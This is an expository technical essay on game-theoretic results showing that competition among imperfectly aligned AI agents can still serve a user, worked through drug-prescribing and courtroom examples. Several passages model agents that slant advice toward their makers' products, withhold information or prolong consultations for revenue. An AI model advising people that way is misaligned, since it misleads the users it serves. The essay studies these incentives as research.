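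Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays far from its expected value. For a single pair of action and state, the average over $k$ agents misses the user's utility by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. With $m$ pairs, the chance of at least one such miss is at most $m$ times as large. To keep that chance below $p$, it is enough to have

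$$k>\frac{\ln(2m/p)}{2\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

With 100 pairs, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the numerator is $\ln 4000\approx 8.29$ and the denominator is 0.02, so about 415 agents suffice. The table shows results for other numbers of pairs and other errors, with the chance of failure still at 5 per cent.

| Action–state pairs | Alignment error | Agents that suffice |
|---|---|---|
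| 100 | 0.1 | 415 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 645 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1,659 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 41,471 |

More complicated decisions add little to the number of models needed, but greater precision requires many more. An error of 0.1 already allows the user to lose 0.2 in utility, and no current market offers her hundreds of independently trained frontier models.

The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because it gives every agent the same weight, while the condition allows the best weights. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a result J. G. Wendel proved in 1963 about the chance that the convex hull of random points contains a given target. Suppose the points are distributed symmetrically about the target and, with probability one, any $d$ of their errors (their differences from the target) are linearly independent. Then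 the hull of $2d$ points in $d$ dimensions has an even chance of containing the target. For 100 pairs, 200 agents therefore have an even chance of allowing an exact fit. Wendel's formula gives a chance of zero with 100 agents and about 99.9 per cent with 250. Being able to rescale the weights and add a constant can only improve these odds.

The assumption about the errors is restrictive where the user's utility is exactly 0 or 1. An agent whose expected utility equals hers cannot err there, because numbers between 0 and 1 can have an expected value of 1 only if they always equal 1, and the same holds for 0. The doctor's utility is always 0 or 1, so the assumption would make every agent perfectly aligned. Rescaling her utility to the middle half of the range leaves room for errors, but an error of 0.1 on her original scale becomes 0.05 on the new one, and the bound rises from 415 agents to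 1,659.

A shared bias is a more serious problem. Suppose the agents undervalue the unpatented drug by 0.2 on average, perhaps because they all learned from the same medical literature, with some variation between agents. As more agents join, the variation averages out but the 0.2 remains. Better weights can remove it only if some agents overvalue the drug. If no agent's error differs from 0.2 by more than 0.1, every agent undervalues the drug by at least 0.1, and so does every weighted average.

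Hayakawa and colleagues show how the required number of agents depends on such lopsidedness. Choose any scale on which an agent can err upwards or downwards, such as how highly it values one drug, and find the share of agents that err in the rarer direction or not at all. The smallest share over all possible scales is the target's *Tukey depth*, $\alpha$. The number $N$ of agents needed for at least an even chance of surrounding the target satisfies

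$$\tfrac12\ \le\ \alpha N\ \le\ 3d+1 .$$

If only one agent in a thousand does not undervalue the unpatented drug, $\alpha$ is at most 0.001, and it takes at least 500 agents to have an even chance of meeting the condition. If all of them undervalue it, $\alpha$ is zero and no number of agents is enough. The case for competition among well-meant but imperfect models depends heavily on how correlated the errors of real models are, which is an empirical question.

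### Users whose aims do not add up

A weighted sum lets one agent's gain make up for another's loss at a fixed rate. Some users would not accept that trade. For example, a doctor may want a treatment that is both effective and tolerable, with utility equal to the lower of the treatment's effectiveness and tolerability scores. One agent cares only about effectiveness and the other only about tolerability. A harsh drug scores 1 for effectiveness and 0 for tolerability, a gentle one scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores ½ on both. Each agent is indifferent between the compromise and a coin toss between the two extreme drugs, so any weighted sum of their utilities values the two options equally. The doctor gets ½ from the compromise and 0 from the coin toss, so the alignment error is at least 0.25.

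Goods that work only in combination cause the same problem. Suppose two drugs from rival makers cure a disease when taken together but do nothing separately, and each agent cares only whether the prescription includes its own drug. A coin toss between prescribing both drugs and prescribing neither gives each agent an expected utility of ½, and so does a coin toss between prescribing only the first drug and only the second. But the patient is cured half the time under the first coin toss and never under the second.

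These examples fail the condition because each agent values only some of the user's goals. The condition requires her utility to be linear in the *agents' utilities*, which can themselves be arbitrarily complex. For example, whether a drug suits a patient depends jointly on the drug and the disease, but this caused no problem with the two makers' agents because each agent's utility included it. The first example would meet the condition if one agent valued effective and tolerable treatment jointly, even if that agent also had a bias that another agent offset.

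A forum post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, defends weighted sums against the related wish to add a term for equality to a powerful AI's goals. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to base such an AI's goals on what people would want on reflection.) The post argues that intuitions about distributing goods are a poor guide to distributing utility, and that anyone who accepts the theorem's axioms should drop the extra term. That may be good advice for someone designing an AI to serve everybody, but it doesn't help the doctor. She is entitled to want both effectiveness and tolerability, and her agents are rival advisers whose interests she has no obligation to consider.

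Agents can also rank outcomes exactly as the user does and still fail the condition. Suppose everyone values a cure at 1 and no improvement at 0, but the user values partial relief at 0.9 and every agent values it at 0.2. The agents are then indifferent between certain relief and a one-in-five chance of a cure, while the user loses 0.7 in expected utility by taking the gamble, so the error is at least 0.35. If one agent valued relief at 0.2 and another at 1, weights of one eighth and seven eighths would match the user's utility exactly.

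What the agents know determines whether it matters how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, or only how they rank them. If any agent can reveal the state and there are no ties, agreement on rankings is enough, because the user's best action in each state is also every agent's favourite. Any agent can then get its best possible result by telling her the truth, so no equilibrium leaves her worse off than if she knew the state. The strength of preferences matters when some risk remains that nobody can resolve. Agents that care little for partial relief may then prefer to keep her from learning how poor the odds of a cure are.

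Finally, agents may care about things that the user's action does not determine. A maker of flu drugs gains when flu is common, but nothing its agent tells the doctor changes how common flu is. The constant $c$ could therefore vary with the state without weakening the guarantee. Revenue from the conversation itself, however, can weaken it. An agent that earns money from long consultations may decline to give a short, helpful answer even if it would gain from the resulting prescription. If such revenue can change an agent's payoff by at most $\kappa$, the user may lose up to $\kappa$ times the sum of the weights, on top of $2\varepsilon$. With the two drug makers, whose weights add up to 2, a side payment worth 0.05 could lower the doctor's utility by up to another 0.1.

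### Only the outcomes that can arise

Collina and colleagues have a general reply to the complaint that the condition is too strict. When agents' goals differ systematically, they expect the user to be close to the hull if the agents are varied enough. They also observe that, in the game where the user picks one agent, their proof uses much less than the definition demands. Let "eq" mark averages over the outcomes of an equilibrium and "best" mark averages over the outcomes that an aligned agent would bring about. The proof needs only

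$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[U_i]+c\le \mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[u]+\varepsilon
\quad\text{and}\quad
\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[U_i]+c\ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{best}}[u]-\varepsilon .$$

Both requirements concern averages, and each limits the error in only one direction, so the weighted sum need not be close to the user's utility for every outcome. For example, the agents may disagree strongly with the user about a treatment that no sensible doctor would prescribe, because neither average includes that outcome.

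In the milder example of the unpatented drug, the error over all conceivable outcomes is 0.25. But if equilibrium play already leads the doctor to the suitable drug every time, as an aligned agent would, the two averages are taken over the same outcomes, and some constant satisfies both inequalities with zero error.

The weaker requirement is much harder to check in advance. Checking the full condition requires only the utility functions, while checking this one also requires the equilibria, which the theorem is supposed to characterize. Even the full condition is hard to verify for commercial models, because their makers do not publish utility functions. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit an existing set of models for it and how developers could train models to satisfy it.

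## The proof: why some agent always gains by helping the user

If the user does much worse than she would with an aligned agent, at least one of her actual agents could gain by telling her more. Collina and colleagues turn this observation into their main theorem. Suppose the agents meet the market alignment condition with error $\varepsilon$, and the user would act the same way whichever agent started helping her. Then her expected utility in every Nash equilibrium is at least the aligned benchmark minus $2\varepsilon$.

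### The argument, step by step

Take any equilibrium, and let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}$ denote an average over its outcomes. Let $C^*$ be the conversation rule that an aligned agent would choose, and let the aligned benchmark $V^*$ be what the user gets from a lone agent using $C^*$. Suppose one agent switches to $C^*$ while the others keep their rules. The user sees the switch and responds as well as she can. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ denote an average over the resulting outcomes.

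1. After the switch, the user gets at least $V^*$. She could ignore all the other agents and talk only to the one that switched, which would give her exactly $V^*$, and her best response cannot be worse than that. So $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[u]\ge V^*$.

2. The agent that switched does not gain, because in equilibrium no agent gains by changing only its own rule. This holds for every agent $i$:
$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U_i]\le \mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[U_i].$$

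3. Multiply each agent's inequality by its alignment weight $w_i$ and add them up. The weights are not negative, so every inequality keeps its direction:
$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U_i]\le \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[U_i].$$

4. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, a fact known as linearity of expectation. The sum can therefore move inside the average on each side:
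$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\sum_i w_i U_i\Big]\le \mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}\Big[\sum_i w_i U_i\Big].$$

5. By the market alignment condition, the weighted sum is within $\varepsilon$ of $u-c$ at every outcome. The left side is therefore at least $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[u]-c-\varepsilon$, and the right side is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[u]-c+\varepsilon$.

6. The constant $c$ cancels, which leaves
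$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[u]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[u]-2\varepsilon\ \ge\ V^*-2\varepsilon.$$

The same argument applies to any set of conversation rules, whether or not they are an equilibrium. If the rules leave the user $L$ below the aligned benchmark, the weighted sum of the agents' gains from switching to $C^*$ is at least $L-2\varepsilon$. When $L$ is larger than $2\varepsilon$, this sum is positive, so at least one agent gains by switching and the rules are not an equilibrium. If the weights add up to $W$, some agent gains at least $(L-2\varepsilon)/W$.

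Which agent gains depends on what the agents are doing. In the market with two drug makers, each agent gets ½ for a suitable prescription and ½ for a sale, and both weights are 1. Suppose drug A suits 30% of patients and drug B suits the rest.

| What the agents do | Doctor | A's agent | B's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| A's agent recommends A to the 30 it suits and to 30 others; B's agent stays silent | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
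| Either agent reveals which drug suits each patient | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

When both agents are silent, the doctor prescribes B to everyone, and A's agent would gain 0.30 by revealing the truth. When A's agent gives slanted advice, B's agent would gain 0.30 by revealing the truth. The doctor would gain 0.30 in either case, and with these weights and no alignment error, the agents' gains must add up to the same amount.

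The bound contains $2\varepsilon$ because the error can count against the user twice, once in each of the two averages. A small example reaches the bound exactly. Suppose a safe treatment is worth 0.5 to the doctor, the right drug is worth 0.7 and the wrong drug is worth 0. Two drugs are equally likely to be right, so she chooses the safe treatment unless she learns more about which one is right. Every agent values both the safe treatment and the right drug at 0.6, and the wrong drug at 0. The alignment error is 0.1. No agent can gain by speaking, so silence is an equilibrium, and the doctor gets 0.2 less than she would if she knew the right drug.

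Step 1 of the proof depends on the user being skilled enough to notice that an agent has switched and to understand what its answers now mean. If she kept treating an honest agent as a slanted one, the switch might not change her decisions, and the agent would then have no reason to make it.

### Why it must not matter which agent switches

Step 4 uses the same "new" outcomes for every agent, although each agent's inequality describes a different agent switching to $C^*$. This is valid under the *same-outcome condition*, which requires that, whatever rules the agents start from, the joint distribution of the user's actions and the state is the same whichever agent switches.

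Without it, step 3 could add the utility A's agent gets from one set of prescriptions to the utility B's agent gets from another. The market alignment condition relates the sum of the agents' utilities to the doctor's utility only when every agent's utility comes from the same outcome, so we could infer nothing from a mixed total about how well she does.

Collina and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever $C^*$ lets the user learn the best action given everything that she and the agents know. She takes that action no matter who taught it to her. The simplest case is one in which messages are long enough for an agent to hand over all its information. (Exact ties need some care. If two actions are equally good for the user but not for the agents, what the other agents say could tip her from one to the other. This cannot happen if $C^*$ reveals everything, because her final beliefs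 are then the same whoever switched, and her fixed tie-breaking rule picks the same action.)

When messages are too short for this, the theorem's conclusion can fail even with zero alignment error. Suppose a patient takes one drug from each of two makers, A and B, and the doctor faces three independent yes-or-no questions: the diagnosis, whether to raise the dose of A's drug, and whether to raise the dose of B's. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Both agents know all three answers, but each can send only a single yes or no. The table shows what each player gains when the doctor gets a question right.

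| Question she gets right | Doctor | A's agent | B's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dose of A's drug | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Dose of B's drug | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Each agent also gets a fixed 0.2, which keeps its utility between 0 and 1. The two agents' utilities add up to the doctor's utility plus 0.4, so the market alignment condition holds exactly.

An aligned agent would use its one answer to give the diagnosis. The doctor would then guess the two doses and get each right half the time, for an expected utility of 0.8. But in one equilibrium, each agent reports the dose of its own maker's drug, so the doctor has to guess the diagnosis and her expected utility is only 0.7. If A's agent switched to the diagnosis, it would gain 0.15 from better diagnoses but lose 0.2 from worse dosing of A's drug. Each agent would gain 0.25 if the other switched, but neither will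 switch. If the agents could send three yes-or-no answers instead of one, either could tell the doctor everything, and her utility would be 1 in every equilibrium.

The proof also assumes that every agent with a positive weight can adopt $C^*$. This always holds in the main game, where all the agents have the same information, but it may fail if one drug maker has trial data that another lacks. In their follow-up on personalisation, Collina and colleagues therefore compare the user's utility with a lower benchmark, which is what she would get from an aligned agent limited to *shared conversation rules*. These are rules that any of the relevant agents could carry out with its own information.

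If the state is a list of independent facts and each agent knows some of them, a shared rule can use only the facts they all know. But agents do not always need the same data to share a rule. Suppose one has a test that is right 90 per cent of the time and another has a separate test that is right 80 per cent of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. The first can add random errors to its results until they are as reliable as the second's, so both can offer the user an 80 per cent test. The follow-up uses this benchmark in a game where each user deals with only one agent. If a user could consult both, she would learn more from two separate tests than from one, and the outcome might again depend on which agent switched.

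### A judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer

Meeting the market alignment condition does not help the user if the agents ignore one another. Collina and colleagues demonstrate this with a courtroom game that changes the numbers from the earlier one and adds a second lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defence lawyer only from acquittals, but each gains more when the verdict is correct.

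| Verdict and truth | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict, guilty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict, innocent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit, guilty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit, innocent | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's in every row, so the condition holds exactly with a weight of 1 on each lawyer and no constant.

Now suppose each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear from nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows only that defendants are more likely guilty than innocent will convict them all. The defence lawyer has to give her some reason to acquit. His best investigation reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones, and "guilty" for the rest. Among 90 typical defendants, 60 are guilty and 30 are innocent, so the report is "innocent" for 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge is then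 indifferent between the verdicts for these 60, and she acquits them.

She actually hears from both lawyers, but the prosecutor has told her nothing, so she follows the defence's reports. She convicts 30 guilty defendants, acquits the other 30 guilty ones and acquits all 30 innocent ones. Her average payoff is

$$\frac{30\times 2+30\times 1+30\times 2}{90}=\frac{5}{3},$$

whereas a judge who knew the truth would get 2. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer. Two informed sources whose interests add up exactly to hers have given her nothing of value.

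But the two lawyers' plans are not an equilibrium. The prosecutor gets 2 for each of 30 convictions, an average of 2/3. If he revealed the truth, the judge would convict all 60 guilty defendants, and the prosecutor's average would double to 4/3. The defence lawyer's average would fall from 1 to 2/3, so he would not reveal the truth. Together, the lawyers would gain 1/3, the same amount as the judge.

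The prosecutor could do better than telling the truth by clearing just 3 of the 30 innocent defendants and not distinguishing the others. The group that the defence calls innocent would then contain 30 guilty people and 27 innocent ones, and the judge would convict all 57. The prosecutor would average about 1.63, compared with 1.33 for telling the truth, and the judge would get 1.7. The defence lawyer's average would drop to about 0.07, so he would then gain by revealing the truth. The theorem rules out every resting point at which the judge gets less than 2, but it does not show how the lawyers would reach a better one or how long they would take.

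We can also show more briefly why the judge must get 2 in equilibrium. The prosecutor can secure 4/3 by revealing everything, whatever the defence does, and the defence lawyer can likewise secure 2/3. Neither accepts less in equilibrium, so together they get at least 2. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so she gets at least 2.

Senders with exactly opposed interests can secure their full-revelation payoffs in the same way. But those payoffs always add up to the same number, however well the receiver does, so Ravindran and Cui need their nonlinearity condition to show that she learns the truth. In the courtroom game, the lawyers' combined payoff is the judge's utility, so this condition isn't needed.

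### What the weights do

Nobody in the game needs to know the alignment weights, because the proof uses them only in step 3, when adding up the agents' inequalities. If several sets of weights fit the user's utility, the proof can use whichever set gives the smallest error.

An agent with a weight of zero drops out of the sum. If a hostile agent joins, it can be given a weight of zero while the others keep their old weights, so the guarantee is no weaker as long as the same-outcome condition still holds. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues make this explicit by requiring alignment only from some subset of the agents. In a large market, that is much easier to believe than a claim about every company.

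In an exact equilibrium, the size of the weights does not affect the bound either, because $\varepsilon$ measures the gap that remains on the user's scale after the weights are applied. The doctor gets the full aligned benchmark even when the two drug makers are so biased that their weights must be large.

### Agents that are only close to equilibrium

The weights matter when the agents are not quite in equilibrium. A company may not bother to retrain a model for a tiny gain, or may fail to find the improvement. Suppose no agent could gain more than $\eta$ by changing its rule. Collina and colleagues do not state a result for this case, but their proof yields one with a single change. Step 2 becomes

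$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U_i]\le \mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[U_i]+\eta .$$

Multiplying by the weights and adding up puts an extra $\eta\sum_i w_i$ on the right side, and the remaining steps are unchanged. The user is therefore guaranteed

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[u]\ \ge\ V^*-2\varepsilon-\eta\sum_i w_i .$$

With the two drug makers and $\eta=0.01$, the extra loss that this allows depends heavily on how biased the agents are.

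| Share of each agent's utility that comes from selling its own drug | Sum of weights | Extra loss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |

In the last row there is no guarantee at all, since the doctor's utility cannot fall by more than 1.

An example shows how the loss in the middle row can arise. Suppose A and B each suit half of 100 patients, and both agents recommend the wrong drug for the same 10 patients, five who need A and five who need B. The doctor is right 90 times in 100. If either agent corrected the mistakes, she would be right every time, but each maker would sell as much as before. Only a tenth of each agent's utility depends on whether the drug suits the patient, so each would gain 0.01. If correcting the mistakes is the only change available and costs more than that, both agents will leave them in place, and the doctor's loss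 of 0.10 equals the bound. An agent with more options could have reason to change its advice even then, because slanting it towards its own drug would earn more than correcting it.

Under strong bias, the theorem therefore still holds for perfect optimisers but can easily fail for real ones, because a heavily biased agent gains little from preventing mistakes that do not affect its sales. The guarantee in the follow-up has the same weakness. Collina and colleagues allow for an error in their description of each agent's utility, and the user can lose more from that error when the agents she relies on care less about what she does.

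### A constant that depends on the state

Collina and colleagues use a constant, but their proof also works with a term $c(y)$ that depends on the state $y$. The weighted sum then has to match $u(a,y)-c(y)$, and step 5 has $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[c(y)]$ on the left and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{eq}}[c(y)]$ on the right. Each state has the same probability before and after the switch, so the two averages are equal and cancel, as the constant did.

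This can make the condition far easier to meet. Consider an agent that gets ½ when the doctor's prescription suits the patient and another ½ when flu is common, because its maker sells flu drugs. With a fixed constant, the alignment error is at least 0.5, which is too large to guarantee the doctor anything. This is because the agent gets ½ both from a suitable prescription when flu is rare and from an unsuitable one when flu is common, while the doctor gets 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the constant can depend on whether flu is common, a weight of 2 on this agent reduces the error to zero.

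We cannot move a payment that depends on the doctor's action into the constant this way. If the agent earned its second ½ whenever she prescribed its maker's drug, switching to $C^*$ could change how often she prescribed it. The two averages would then differ, and only another agent with the opposite bias could cancel the difference.

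## Users who are imperfect, and users who pick one agent

The main theorem applies only when an aligned agent could teach the user her exact best action, not just come close. Suppose the doctor ends up valuing drug A at 0.71 and drug B at 0.70 if A's agent switches to the aligned agent's conversation rule, but the reverse if B's agent switches. Her utility changes by at most 0.01, yet all of these prescriptions move from one maker to the other. The agents' gains from switching then come from very different sets of prescriptions, so they cannot be added together as the proof requires.

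Collina and colleagues offer two ways to avoid this problem. The user can let her choices change gradually with her beliefs, so that a small difference in belief no longer flips her decision, or she can evaluate the agents in advance and use only one.

### Choosing better actions more often

In the first version, the user has fixed habits. In every round she honestly tells each agent the utility she currently expects from each action, which Collina and colleagues call *straightforward* conversation. She then chooses by *quantal response*, a standard model of imperfect choice in behavioural economics. If $\mu_a$ is the utility she expects from action $a$ after all the conversations, she chooses it with probability

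$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda\mu_a}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda\mu_{a'}}}.$$

A user with $\lambda=0$ picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best action. With $\lambda=10$, a doctor who values two drugs at 0.8 and 0.6 prescribes the better one 88 per cent of the time. If she values them at 0.71 and 0.70, she prescribes the better one 52.5 per cent of the time, so swapping the two estimates shifts only five prescriptions in a hundred from one drug to the other.

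Choosing this way costs her little when $\lambda$ is large. Write $Z$ for the denominator of the formula and $H$ for the entropy of her choice, a measure of how widely it is spread over the actions. Taking logarithms of the formula and averaging shows that she expects $(\ln Z-H)/\lambda$. Since $Z$ includes the term for the best action, $\ln Z$ is at least $\lambda$ times the best action's utility. She therefore falls short of that utility by at most $H/\lambda$, and entropy is never more than the logarithm of the number of actions, $|\mathcal A|$. Her loss is at most

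$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{\lambda}.$$

The price of a large $\lambda$ is that her choices become more sensitive to small errors. Suppose some reference conversation rule always brings her estimates within $\varepsilon_u$ of what she would believe if she knew everything the agents know, whichever agent uses it. Her estimates after two different agents' switches then differ by at most $2\varepsilon_u$. The probabilities of the resulting outcomes differ, added up over all outcomes, by at most

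$$\delta=e^{4\lambda\varepsilon_u}-1.$$

Theorem 2 of the paper weakens the same-outcome condition, requiring only that the outcomes differ by at most $\delta$. If the user gets $V$ from a lone agent using the reference rule, she gets at least $V-2\varepsilon-\delta$ in every equilibrium. The proof adds up the agents' gains as before and subtracts $\delta$ for the mismatch between one agent's switch and another's. If the alignment weights sum to more than 1, the mismatch grows in proportion to their sum.

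### A step that needs repair

The proof of Theorem 2 treats the user's utility after one agent switches as equal to $V$, what she would get from that agent alone, even though she still hears the other agents. This is harmless in the main theorem because a user who responds optimally can ignore the other agents. A user with fixed habits doesn't ignore them, and even true information can leave her worse off.

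For example, suppose $\lambda=10$ and the switching agent's evidence puts drug A ahead of drug B by 0.5. The doctor prescribes A 99.3 per cent of the time and does 0.497 better on average than if she always prescribed B. Now another agent reveals whether A's lead is 0.2 or 0.8, which are equally likely. A is better either way, so this information should change nothing. But when the lead is 0.2 she prescribes B 12 per cent of the time, and her average advantage across the two cases falls to 0.488.

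The theorem's own condition allows a repair, because it limits the difference between two agents' switches to $\delta$ whatever rules the agents start from, even if some of them say nothing useful. We can therefore replace the other agents with silent ones, one at a time, until the user is in effect talking to a single agent. Each replacement changes her utility by at most $\delta$. With $k$ agents and weights that add up to 1, the guarantee becomes $V-2\varepsilon-k\delta$.

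### Talking until both sides agree

The theorem is useful only if conversation can bring the user's estimates close to the truth. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior must have the same estimate of any quantity once their estimates are common knowledge between them. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that on the order of $1/(q\zeta^2)$ messages bring their estimates within $\zeta$ of each other with probability at least $1-q$, however much each of them knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends this kind of result to estimates of many quantities at once, such as the utilities of several drugs.

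These speakers are far from ordinary people. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice answers 90 per cent. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average. Aaronson also shows how agents with limited computing power could imitate such a conversation, but the computation required grows exponentially in $1/(q^3\zeta^6)$, and he calls the procedure impractical. The user in Collina and colleagues' second model still forms her beliefs as these speakers do, and only her final choice is imperfect.

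Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a drug works only if exactly one of two genes has a mutation, and each gene has one with probability ½. The doctor knows whether the first gene has a mutation, and the agent knows whether the second does. Each puts the chance that the drug works at 50 per cent, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although they could be certain if they shared what they know about the genes.

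The loss can be much larger with more options. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each hold a random number, say from 0 to 99, and the correct action is the last two digits of their sum. The reward is slightly higher when the answer is 00, so both players favour 00 from the start, whatever their own numbers, and telling each other which answer they favour changes nothing. They are right once in a hundred times, even though either player could have read out its number and let the other work out the answer.

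### When agreement does mean accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that agreement between two sides implies accuracy when their information is substitutable. Readings from two bathroom scales are substitutable, because someone who has just used one scale learns little from the other. The two halves of a telephone number are not, because each is useless without the other.

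Let $S$ be any set of things the user might have observed, and $T$ any set of things the agents might have observed. Subscripts on $\mu$ list what an estimate is based on, so $\mu_{x_A T}$ is the estimate of someone who knows the user's exact observation $x_A$ but knows only that the agents' observation lies in $T$. Information is *substitutable* if, for every $S$ and $T$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\mu_{x_A x_B}-\mu_{x_A T})^2\mid S,T\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[(\mu_{S x_B}-\mu_{ST})^2\mid S,T\big].$$

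Both sides measure how far an estimate moves when a person learns the agents' exact observation $x_B$. On the left, she already knows $x_A$, and on the right she knows only that it lies in $S$. The condition therefore requires that the agents' evidence move the estimate no further for someone who has the user's evidence than for someone who lacks it. In the two-gene example, the left side is ¼ and the right side is 0 before anyone speaks, so the condition fails. In Collina and colleagues' game, the condition must hold for the user's utility from every action.

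The condition also has to hold for every $S$ and $T$, since the two sides' information may overlap at first but not later. Frongillo and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob see the same coin toss, each hold a private bit, and estimate the probability that their bits differ. That probability is 10 per cent after heads and 90 per cent after tails, so they give the same estimate. The condition holds at first because most of what each knows comes from the coin, which the other has also seen. Once the coin is common knowledge, only the two bits matter, and neither is useful without the other, so the condition no longer holds.

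Under the full condition, if the average squared gap between the two estimates is $g$, the average squared distance of either from the pooled estimate is at most $6g^{1/3}$. Collina and colleagues use a stronger version, in which the user's error is at most $10\zeta^{1/3}$ in every case where the estimates are within $\zeta$ of each other. Frongillo and colleagues prove a bound with the same power of $\zeta$, but only for the average error, which can be small even if a few errors are large. The published argument therefore needs a further step.

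### The bound in numbers

Theorem 5 of Collina and colleagues' paper combines these results. After $K$ rounds, with substitutable information, the user is guaranteed

$$\text{OPT}-2\varepsilon-\frac{\ln|\mathcal A|}{\lambda}-\Big(e^{40\lambda\zeta^{1/3}}-1\Big)-20\zeta^{1/3}-3q,
\qquad \zeta=\sqrt{\frac{3|\mathcal A|}{Kq}},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement. The proof passes through Theorem 2, but it does not need the extra $\delta$ terms of the repair. It already assumes that the user's estimates are accurate while all the agents are talking, and this gives her close to OPT after a switch without any comparison with a lone agent.

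Suppose the user has ten actions and accepts a loss of about 0.05 from each main source besides alignment error.

| Source of loss | Term | Value chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | $\ln 10/\lambda$ | $\lambda\approx 46$ | 0.05 |
| Outcomes depend on which agent switches | $e^{40\lambda\zeta^{1/3}}-1$ | $\zeta\approx 1.9\times10^{-14}$ | 0.05 |
| Conversation ends without agreement | $3q$ | $q\approx 0.017$ | 0.05 |
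| Errors in her estimates | $20\zeta^{1/3}$ | as above | 0.0005 |

The number of rounds is then

$$K=\frac{3|\mathcal A|}{\zeta^2 q}\approx\frac{30}{(1.9\times10^{-14})^2\times 0.017}\approx 5\times10^{30}.$$

If a pair had exchanged a billion rounds a second since the Big Bang, it would have completed less than a ten-thousandth of the rounds. Halving all the losses would multiply the number of rounds by about 7,600.

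This figure is the number of rounds the proof needs in the worst case, and a real user may need far fewer. The condition on information is strong enough that one exchange suffices. Suppose the agent states its exact estimate for every action, and let $T$ be the set of observations that would have led it to state those numbers. Its estimates are the same for every observation in $T$, so the right side of the inequality above is zero. The left side must then also be zero, so the user's estimates already match the pooled ones.

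Frongillo and colleagues prove a version of this for rounded estimates. If both sides round to the nearest multiple of $r$, the average squared error is at most $r^2$. Ten estimates given to six decimal places, sixty digits in total, are therefore accurate enough for the losses in the table. Bedaywi and colleagues likewise find that substitutability already implies that a short, useful conversation exists.

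The one-exchange argument also reduces what Theorem 5 adds. An agent that can state exact estimates can teach the user her exact best action, so the main theorem already covers a user who responds optimally. Theorem 5 extends the guarantee to users who choose imperfectly, but its assumption about information is weaker only if the messages are too coarse to carry exact estimates.

The result is also fragile when information is only nearly substitutable. Frongillo and colleagues show that if the inequality fails by up to $\eta$, on average over the cases that a conversation might separate, the average squared error can grow by up to $\eta$. With $\eta=0.0001$, the typical error could be 0.01. Even if the error never exceeded 0.01, a user with $\lambda=46$ would have no guarantee, because the bound on her loss from errors, $e^{4\lambda\times0.01}-1$, is about 5.3 and her utility is at most 1.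 A smaller $\lambda$ makes her less sensitive to errors but also makes her choose less well. The combined bound on these two losses is smallest at $\lambda\approx6.7$, where it is still 0.65. Her actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not rule out one of this size.

### Dealing with only one agent

A hospital might test several diagnostic systems and then sign a contract with one of them. Collina and colleagues model this as a *selection game*. The agents commit to their conversation rules as before. The user works out the expected utility of consulting each agent alone, across all the cases she might face, and picks the best agent. She then consults only that agent and responds to it optimally. Every agent's utility depends on what she does, whether or not she picked it. An agent therefore benefits from being picked only if that would change her decisions in its favour.

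Assuming only market alignment, Theorem 6 guarantees a user who picks one agent at least $V^*-2\varepsilon$ in every equilibrium, where $V^*$ is the aligned benchmark. Suppose she gets less in some equilibrium. She picked the best agent on offer, so every agent offers her less than $V^*$. If any agent switched to the aligned agent's rule $C^*$, it would offer her exactly $V^*$ and she would pick it. What follows would depend only on her conversation with $C^*$, so the outcomes would be the same whichever agent had switched. In equilibrium no agent gains from switching, and the weighted-sum step from the main theorem then gives her at least $V^*-2\varepsilon$, a contradiction.

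The same-outcome condition now holds automatically because only one agent sends her messages. It no longer matters whether she learns the best action from $C^*$, how little information a message can carry, or whether her information overlaps with the agents'.

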